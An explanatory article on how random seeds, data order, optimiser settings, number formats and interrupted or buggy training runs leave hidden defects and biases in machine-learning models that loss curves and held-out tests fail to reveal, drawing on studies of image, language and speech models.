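# How training settings and interrupted runs leave hidden defects in machine-learning models

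## What a training run consists of and how a defect stays hidden

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training run sets these weights. Software feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, often hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers then judge the result mainly by the loss curve, which plots the error during training, and by a held-out test, which scores the model on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training data. Both can look normal while the model carries a flaw that may surface only once people use it. The flaw may come from a badly chosen setting, a fault in the training code, a chip that multiplied wrongly, or an interruption after which the run resumed without part of its state.

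### The parts of a run

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on a set of examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Calculating the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a small sample called a batch. Sampling makes the gradient noisy. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, writes the batch gradient as the true gradient plus a random error that averages to zero.

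Engineers choose the remaining quantities, the hyperparameters, before or during the run. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Its schedule usually raises the rate from near zero to a peak, a phase called warmup, and then lowers it, typically along a cosine curve. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Engineers first used it to limit overfitting. Apte considers overfitting unlikely now that training examples far outnumber weights, and says the main benefits of weight decay today are steadier training and a lower final loss. The random seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run's state from which training can resume, and a complete one includes more than the weights.

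*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained its 32-billion-weight model for 1.1 million steps on batches of about 20 million tokens, or about 22 trillion tokens in all. The learning rate rose to 0.00015 over the first 3,000 steps and stayed there. Instead of lowering it at the end, the team averaged the weights of six late checkpoints. Weight decay was 0.06. The software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a crash would lose at most about five billion tokens of work.

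That was the first stage, pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most developers now follow it with mid-training, which continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, often with longer documents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

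The stages differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-weight model whose training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the processors used to train most models). Pretraining, mid-training and the extension to long documents took roughly 47 of those days, including time lost to crashes and restarts. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL took about nine, during which the team ran each stage several times with different learning rates. The order of the stages also varies. The K2 Team put a final round of supervised fine-tuning after RL for its largest model. In either order, each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, including any flaws in them.

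### The AdamW update

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights. For large models the usual rule has been AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an older rule, Adam. In the form that the PyTorch library uses, step t of the run changes each weight θ as follows:

```
mₜ = β₁·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)·gₜ
vₜ = β₂·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)·gₜ²
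m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η·λ·θₜ₋₁
```

Here g is the gradient for that weight. The first running average, m, smooths out the noise between batches. The second, v, averages the squared gradient, so it tracks how large the weight's recent gradients have been. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the influence of older gradients fades from these averages. With the K2 Team's values of 0.9 and 0.95, the averages cover roughly the last ten and twenty steps. The learning rate at that step is η, the weight decay is λ, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

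Dividing m̂ by the square root of v̂ makes the size of a weight's step depend mainly on how consistent its gradients are, not how large they are. If the gradient keeps the same sign and size from step to step, the ratio is near 1 in magnitude and the weight moves by about η, but if the sign flips at random, the ratio stays near 0 and the weight hardly moves.

The two lines with hats are the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps, as *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (2026) explains. At step 1, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, m is only 0.1·g and v is only 0.05·g². Dividing by 0.1 and 0.05 restores g and g², and the weight moves by η. Without the correction, it would move by 0.45·η, or by about 3.2·η with β₂ = 0.999, the default that Loshchilov and Hutter gave. The correction depends on the step count t, so t belongs in the optimiser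 state along with the two averages.

The last term is the weight decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter separated from the gradient. Many earlier programs added the decay to the gradient, so it was also divided by √v̂, and weights with large gradients decayed less than the others. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out that PyTorch multiplies the decay by the learning rate. In the original algorithm, only the schedule's multiplier scales it, not the base learning rate. With a base rate of 0.001 and the multiplier at 1, a λ of 0.1 shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step in PyTorch's form and by 10% per step in the original. Anyone who copies a weight decay from a paper needs to know which form it refers to.

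The constants also change between stages of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, a small model, used β₂ = 0.95 and a weight decay of 0.1 in mid-training, then β₂ = 0.999 and no weight decay in supervised fine-tuning. It also gives the coefficient of a small extra penalty in the mid-training loss as 10⁻⁴, but notes that the configured value was 10⁻⁵. A configuration file is evidence of the intended settings, which may differ from those used in the run.

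Apte describes a shift since 2025 from AdamW to Muon, an optimiser that normalises the update for a whole matrix of weights at once. Developers who adopt Muon usually keep AdamW for part of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, reports using Muon for most modules and AdamW for several others, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

### How computers store the numbers

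A floating-point format has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range (how large or small a number can be), and mantissa bits that set its precision (how finely it can separate neighbouring values). The 32-bit format FP32 has ample range and precision. The 16-bit formats use half the memory, but FP16 gives up range and BF16 gives up precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
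|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.05% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | about 0.4% |

In FP16, small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, training software typically uses loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. BF16 doesn't need loss scaling, and *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives that as the reason it became standard. But BF16 is coarser. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding updates of 0.00015 one at a time to a weight of 1 never changes it. Training software therefore keeps some operations in FP32, including the optimiser's updates and the summing of gradients (*ZipCCL*, 2026).

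The choice of number format may barely affect benchmark scores. Qi and colleagues ran one small reasoning model in all three formats, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it scored 50.4% in BF16, 50.6% in FP16 and 51.5% in FP32. They then compared the token probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software, using the same weights in both. The probabilities differed noticeably more in BF16 than in FP16. This training-inference mismatch can disrupt reinforcement learning, but it was not visible in the benchmark scores.

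### Hidden defects, hidden biases and exploitable patterns

A hidden defect is a flaw in a trained model that its loss curve and held-out score do not reveal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one in BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022. For ten days, copies of the same small layers on different GPUs drifted apart when they should have stayed identical, but loss and accuracy looked normal.

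A hidden bias is a hidden defect that systematically favours some outputs, features or groups. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites an image model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink marks. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they already judged cancerous, so the marks predicted cancer in the data.

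An exploitable pattern is a regularity in a model's behaviour that someone who knows of it can use to make the model fail or leak data. A skin-cancer model's reliance on ink marks would probably qualify. Hypothetically, a clinic that earned money from biopsies could mark harmless moles with a pen so that the model flagged them. A bias like this is also an exploitable pattern once somebody knows of it and has a use for it.

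### Why a held-out test misses them

Defects most often stay hidden because a test score is an average over cases, so a large drop in accuracy on a small group barely changes it. Suppose a model answers 90% of all cases correctly, and its accuracy then falls from 90% to 60% on a group that makes up 1% of the data. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 points, to 89.7%, even though the error rate for that group has quadrupled. The change is also hard to see in the training loss, because each point on a curve like the K2 Team's is an average over about 20 million tokens.

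A drop of 0.3 points is hard to tell from chance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three pretraining runs that differed only in their seed and averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points across a set of benchmarks, a spread of half a point. Fine-tuned models can vary more. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI coding agents trained a model with four billion weights, reports standard deviations across three seeds of mostly one to three points, and nearly seven in the worst case. A 0.3-point drop on any of these language benchmarks would go unnoticed, though other kinds of models may vary less.

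A bigger test only partly solves this. More questions reduce sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the test, but they do not reduce the variation between training runs, which can be larger. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a sampling error of 3.4 points, and the variation between runs was about twice that. Repeating the training would help, but a rough calculation from the three pretraining runs above suggests that establishing a difference of 0.3 points would take about six runs of each recipe, which is not feasible for a run of 22 trillion tokens.

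Scoring the group separately works much better, because its accuracy drops by 30 points. D'Amour and colleagues list such stratified evaluation among the standard stress tests. But someone must have thought of the group, and the test must contain enough cases from it. A test of 1,000 cases includes about ten from the group, so right answers fall from nine to six, which could easily be luck. In a test of 10,000, they fall from 90 to 60, which is unlikely to be luck.

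Because the test data come from the same source as the training data, even a perfectly measured score guarantees only the model's aggregate performance on future data from that source, according to D'Amour and colleagues. The skin-lesion model was tested on a random sample of the same images, which has ink around the same kinds of lesion, so relying on ink raises the held-out score. The doctors may also have known things that the images do not show, in which case a model that ignored the ink would score worse. In use there is no ink, because the model is supposed to help with the judgement that the ink records. More images from the same clinics would only confirm the good score, but images taken before anyone had marked the skin would expose the problem. When the data do not determine which features a model should use, models with equal scores can also behave differently just because they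 were trained with different seeds. This is called underspecification.

Some faults appear only under a particular condition that the test does not include, as happened with BLOOM-176B. The software split the model's large layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of certain small layers on each. Because of a bug in the optimiser code, gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, worked only on the first GPU for those small layers. The copies therefore received different updates and drifted apart. The model still worked while it was split, presumably because each copy had adapted to its own part. The fault would appear when someone merged the parts into one file to release the model, fine-tune it or change how it was spread across GPUs. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, and merging raised its test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.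 The BLOOM team found the fault before release, while investigating a different error.

A change of number format can also be such a condition. The simplest way to run a finished model in 16 bits is to convert all of it with one command. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) shows that, in AI weather models, this also rounds the physical fields at every forecast step, which causes overflows in FP16 and substantially reduces forecast skill in BF16. Neither fault appears when the model is tested in FP32.

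A test may miss a defect in a language model because the defect appears only in long outputs. The K2 Team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a short training stage to suppress them. Next-token loss is poor at detecting such loops because it scores the model on existing text, never on long stretches of its own output. A test can also miss a rare defect. If one request in 100,000 triggers it, it will probably not appear in a test of a few thousand prompts.

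## Choosing the random seed and the data order

The random seed determines the initial weights and how the software shuffles the examples, which it usually does once per epoch (a full pass over the training data). If the model uses dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step, the seed also determines which part. In fine-tuning, most weights come from the previous stage, so the seed affects only the order of the examples, any dropout, and the initial values of any parts engineers add for the new task.

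The software may draw these random choices from several generators, and setting one seed may not reach all of them. The experiments in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that process images and text, used three seeds per configuration, but the seed controlled only the initial weights and dropout. All three runs saw the examples in the same order, so the spread in their results probably understated the full effect of the seed. Making the seed control the data order too takes one line of code. Anyone who compares seeds should check that the first few batches differ between runs. Resuming a stopped run as if it had never been interrupted also requires saving the state of every generator.

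Different seeds lead to different models because training can amplify small differences. Each update changes the weights used to compute the next gradient, so two runs that start with nearly the same weights can diverge widely. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated an earlier experiment on image classifiers and confirmed that changing a single bit of the initial weights can cause as much disagreement between two runs as changing the seed, though the result depended on training length.

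This sensitivity helps explain why the effects of separate random sources overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a language model with 300 million weights five times in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image generator, where a third source, the random noise added to the images at every training step, has the largest effect.

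### What underspecification means

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same expected error on data from the training source. A held-out test estimates that error, so its results can't be used to distinguish between models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which of these models the pipeline returns.

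Every well-trained copy of the skin-lesion model would tend to learn the same shortcut from the ink marks on the images, whereas copies from an underspecified pipeline differ. Training several copies therefore helps diagnose the problem. If all of them fail a stress test in the same way, the data are the more likely cause, and if only some fail, the pipeline is underspecified.

Copies trained from different seeds can agree even when the data leaves open which features a model should rely on. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out that different initial weights do not always produce models that differ much. They added a penalty that forces models trained together to rely on different features. On a task of answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while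 relying on different parts of the image. They define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of the volume of all possible weight settings taken up by the largest set of models that have low training and validation error but make different predictions on data from elsewhere.

### Stress tests on images

In their main image-recognition test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger classifier, from one pretrained checkpoint, varying the seed and the method of initializing the new weights. They tested every copy on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged ImageNet test photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets,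 the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. Changing the brightness had a much smaller effect, so the spread depends heavily on the kind of damage. The held-out score was little or no help in predicting which copies would do best on damaged images. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ordinary ImageNet images of the same kinds of object. BiT was trained on far more images and was more accurate throughout, but its copies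 still varied.

D'Amour and colleagues used different random seeds to fine-tune ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies predicted probabilities about equally reliably on every familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that bought such a camera could therefore get good or poor probabilities depending on the seed.

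The evidence from their skin-condition model is weaker. Across ten copies of the model, accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy did. To see whether small groups alone could explain this, the team shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the variation again. Only one of the four skin types they report on varied significantly more with the real labels than with the shuffled ones (p = 0.03), which could easily happen by chance in four tries. The team calls the result exploratory.

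### Many copies of one language model

Language models had already shown a more extreme case. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small final classifier and the order of the examples changed. On held-out examples from MNLI, the fine-tuning dataset, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of examples.

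The team then tested the copies on HANS, which is built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A model using it will label "the doctor visited the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, so testing only those could have missed the problem. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that found that the copies using this shortcut and the copies using grammar sit in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. More training from the same starting point might therefore not have turned one kind into the other.

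All 100 copies shared one pretrained model. The MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models each pretrained from a different seed, let researchers study how the seed affects pretraining. One test measured how closely a model's reading of pronouns followed gender stereotypes about occupations. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports an average score of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between pretraining seeds. The expected standard deviation would be about 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. Retraining the pronoun-reading part 25 more times on several of the models confirmed that the scores for one seed and another differed by about 0.20. A team that downloaded one of these models would get its level of bias without knowing that another seed had produced less.

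van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give a calmer picture. They assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was largely stable across seeds, with two exceptions among the 50 runs: seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model scored unusually low. Both had loss spikes, so an engineer watching the loss curve would have had a warning. The agreement on individual questions was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On questions with four equally common answers, that means two seeds chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Scores for gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable benchmarks more than to real differences in bias.

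It isn't clear that larger models avoid the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities across seeds and found that the larger models they studied grew more alike late in training, while the small ones did not. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, and still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. At three billion weights, the benchmark averages in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* were steady, but the measured effect of the new training method on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, so a single run could have made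 the method look slightly harmful or slightly helpful.

A pretraining seed can also determine how well a model learns a later task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each model to calculate an angle defined by four cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their best accuracies on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models did well on new unmixed questions, whether or not they could answer mixed ones.

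Yang and Park trace the difference to the internal map each model had formed of the cities. When they gave models in a similar setup the true coordinates, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates gave no gain. Copying a good model's internal representation into a poor one also helped, but training the poor model to imitate the good one's outputs did not. They repeated the copying experiment with two of the PolyPythias sizes, and in one case accuracy on questions that require combining two facts rose from 25.6% to 40.3%. The mechanism therefore probably extends beyond toy models, though the sevenfold range comes from an artificial task.

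### Data order and small groups

The seed can change how well a model performs for a small group while overall accuracy stays the same. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced this effect mainly to the order of the training examples. They trained a small network for 300 epochs to predict from survey data whether a person had a high income. Their fairness measure, average odds, is the average of two differences between men and women: the difference in the rate of correct "high" predictions and the difference in the rate of false ones.

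They trained 50 copies with different initial weights but the same data order, and 50 with the same initial weights but different orders. The gap between men and women rose and fell almost in step across the copies that shared a data order, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for those that shared initial weights. The gap also changed a lot from one epoch to the next within a single run, long after accuracy had settled.

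High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once in later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. The model was less certain about them, so a few updates could change a prediction. The most recent batches mattered most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch, the checkpoints converged on nearly the same gap, whatever their earlier history. In another test, the team reordered the same data so that the last part of an epoch contained a chosen ratio of high to low earners among women. Accuracy for the groups shifted considerably, while overall accuracy changed little except at extreme ratios. An attacker who controlled the data order could cause such shifts deliberately.

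A similar effect appears in a much larger speech-recognition model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the model on 460 hours of read English with six seeds, and each trainable weight started at the same value in all six runs. The word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong, varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other speakers, it varied by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first test did worst on this one. On a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the model served worst, varied by 4.68 points.

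To judge whether such variation was large, Ginjala and colleagues also changed how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90%. Switching off dropout left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap, so data order is the most likely main cause, although the team did not control small rounding differences between runs. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect but did not remove it, and training for three epochs instead of one increased it.

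These results do not show that initial weights are harmless. The speech model had no random initial weights to vary, and the small income network trained for 300 epochs, which may have been long enough to erase the effect of its initial weights. Jordan lists earlier studies that disagree about which source of variation matters more. In Yang and Park's experiment, a good result depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, and neither did reliably well when the other was changed. Anyone measuring how much a recipe's results vary should change both.

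In fairness research, a gap measured in one run may be specific to that run rather than a result of the training recipe. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) attributes much of the unfairness that researchers have observed in classification to variance between trained models. Ganesh and colleagues suggest checking for this by measuring the gap at the end of many epochs within a single run. In their experiments, the spread of these values closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. The check requires many epochs after accuracy has settled, so it would not have worked for the speech model's single-epoch runs.

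### Separating real differences from measurement noise

Some of the spread between seeds is measurement noise. Two equally good models will get different questions wrong, and on a small test one will score higher by luck. Jordan studied this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, training 60,000 copies of one classifier at each of several training lengths. At the longest training length, the best and worst scores differed by 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images in half, and the quarter of copies that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. If those copies had been better models, most of their advantage would have carried over.

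We can also subtract the noise. Suppose that a fraction pᵢ of the runs get test example i wrong, and that a model's errors on different examples are independent. Chance alone then gives the test error the variance in the last term below, where n is the number of test examples. Subtracting that term from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real variance in model quality.

```
real variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ]
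```

For the longest CIFAR-10 training, the observed standard deviation was 0.15 points, while the estimated real one was 0.033. Jordan also derives a rule of thumb for two-class problems. If the real differences are small and the share of runs that choose a class matches how often that class is correct, the variance due to noise is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test cases. A model with 10% error tested on 1,000 cases would show a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between seeds, even if every seed were equally good. Individual predictions can still depend on chance when the models are equally good. For example, 36% of the copies classified one CIFAR-10 test image correctly.

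Noise does not explain the main stress-test results. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary test but 0.257 on a test made of sketches. D'Amour and colleagues found that randomly distributed errors could explain the spread in their own experiment on the ordinary ImageNet test, but explained it poorly on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and lower for BiT). No plausible amount of noise could explain McCoy and colleagues' range from 0% to 66%.

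A larger test set reduces only the measurement noise, so it checks more directly whether seeds really differ. Ginjala and colleagues expanded their test of speakers with different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The margin of error for a single run became nine times narrower, while the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. The differences between seeds were therefore real, but they were not mainly about fairness, because the accent measure followed overall accuracy almost exactly. Some seeds were worse at unfamiliar speech in general. The gap between ethnic groups depended much less on overall accuracy, so it is better evidence of a hidden bias.

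### When picking the best seed helps

Picking the best of several seeds works only if the seeds differ in quality and the selection test measures that difference. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, the real standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2 points, and the best 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Choosing a seed by its validation score would merely have fitted the validation set. For the larger model, the standard deviation was about 2.1 points because fine-tuning was unstable, and choosing the best run improved performance.

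A held-out score is a poor guide to choosing a seed when the model will be used on different data. In the speech experiment, choosing by that score would have picked the worst seed for Common Voice. In Yang and Park's experiment, the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included only two of the 15 that later generalised best, about as many as a random choice would give. Ranking the models by a simple measurement of the internal map before fine-tuning worked better, but still put only seven of the 15 in the top tenth. The selection test should therefore resemble the intended use, for example with images from the new camera or recordings from the group on which the model performs worst. The chosen model then needs a fresh test of the same kind, because its score on the selection test is partly luck.

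Pretraining usually costs too much to repeat with several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues tried to identify bad seeds early, so that those runs could be abandoned, by tracking statistics of the weights such as their overall size. In the two outlier runs, these statistics began to deviate long before the scores fell. But reliably forecasting final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so abandoning a run at that point would save at most 16% of it.

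## Choosing the learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Engineers usually choose the learning rate, batch size and weight decay by running a sweep. They train many copies of a model with different values, often at a smaller size, and keep the values with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on held-out examples reserved for this purpose. A sweep reliably eliminates settings that make a model fit badly. But models with nearly the same validation loss can still differ in how they treat unusual cases and small groups, and in how much quality they lose to quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run.

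### How the settings select a solution

Like the seed, the settings help determine which of the many sets of weights that fit the data a run ends up with. The effect of the learning rate is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that the loss near a solution is shaped like a valley, ½·h·x², where x is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature, which is high when the valley is narrow. The gradient is then h·x, and a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the distance like this:

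```
x_new = x − η·h·x = (1 − η·h)·x
```

The distance shrinks only if η·h is below 2. Above that, each step lands higher up on the opposite side, and the weights leave the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, they can settle only where the curvature is below 20, while with 0.001 the limit is 2,000. A small learning rate therefore allows narrow solutions that a large one rules out. Real loss surfaces are more complicated, and AdamW has a different limit because it rescales every step, but smaller learning rates still allow narrower solutions.

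Making the batch four times as large halves the random error in the gradient. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the learning rate times the batch gradient from the weights at each step, the randomness that builds up during a run depends roughly on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Enlarging the batch to use more GPUs without changing the learning rate therefore reduces this randomness as well as speeding up the run.

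Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, because a weight shrinks unless the gradients keep renewing it. In PyTorch's form of AdamW, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − η·λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so an old contribution fades over about 1/(η·λ) steps. If the K2 Team used that form, its learning rate of 0.00015 and weight decay of 0.06 give about 110,000 steps, or a tenth of its run. Halving the learning rate would double that time even with the same weight decay. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay can't really be tuned one at a time.

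### Learning rate and shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the world, like the ink marks around skin lesions. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured how the learning rate affects reliance on known shortcuts. One dataset, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images. The team trained most of its models with plain SGD at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly, so by that measure they all fit the training data equally well. It then tested them on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class.

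The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy on such tests across the learning rates tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

| Dataset | Real feature | Shortcut | Model | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | shape of the digit | its colour | fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% to 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | shape of the digit | its colour | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
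| Colored MNIST | shape of the digit | its colour | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% to 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | brighter right digit | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | object in a photograph | digit beside it | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object in a photograph | type of image damage | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% to 47.8% |

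An ordinary held-out test, drawn from the same source as the training data, would have shown almost none of this. When Colored MNIST digits are coloured at random, about a tenth get the expected colour by chance. If the ResNet-18 gets all of those right, its test accuracies of 68.3% at the worst learning rate and 91.5% at the best imply about 65% and 91% on digits with an unexpected colour. Such digits make up only 2.5% of data from the training source, so the held-out accuracies would be about 99.1% and 99.8%, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to about 0.6.

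The learning rate had a strong effect on the ResNets but barely any on the simple fully connected network. Barsbey and colleagues infer that larger, more expressive models are more sensitive to it. The highest rates in the table are close to the limit of what works, because the team stopped raising the rate when any seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy.

The effect was smaller on natural photographs. The team used AdamW to fine-tune a pretrained image model, a Swin Transformer, to predict gender in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is a shortcut. Across learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The lowest learning rate is far smaller than most engineers would choose, so the gain over a sensible default is probably less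 than seven points.

Barsbey and colleagues also suspected that ordinary datasets contain rare, unlabelled shortcuts. They trained ten copies of a ResNet-18 at a low learning rate and ten at a high one on CIFAR-10, then picked out the test images that more than 75% of the high-rate copies and fewer than 25% of the low-rate copies classified correctly. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer showed that the low-rate copies were influenced more by backgrounds, colours and textures, and the high-rate copies more by the object's outline. Such maps are imprecise, and the team chose images on which the two kinds of model differed most. However, when the team used software that separates objects from backgrounds, they also found that high-rate models placed less weight on background pixels.

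### How a few counterexamples can outweigh the rest

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with the tendency of networks to learn simple features first. Early in training, a model on Colored MNIST relies on colour, so it classifies the ordinary digits correctly and the 2.5% of counterexamples incorrectly. A large learning rate then makes the model's weights, and therefore its class scores, grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

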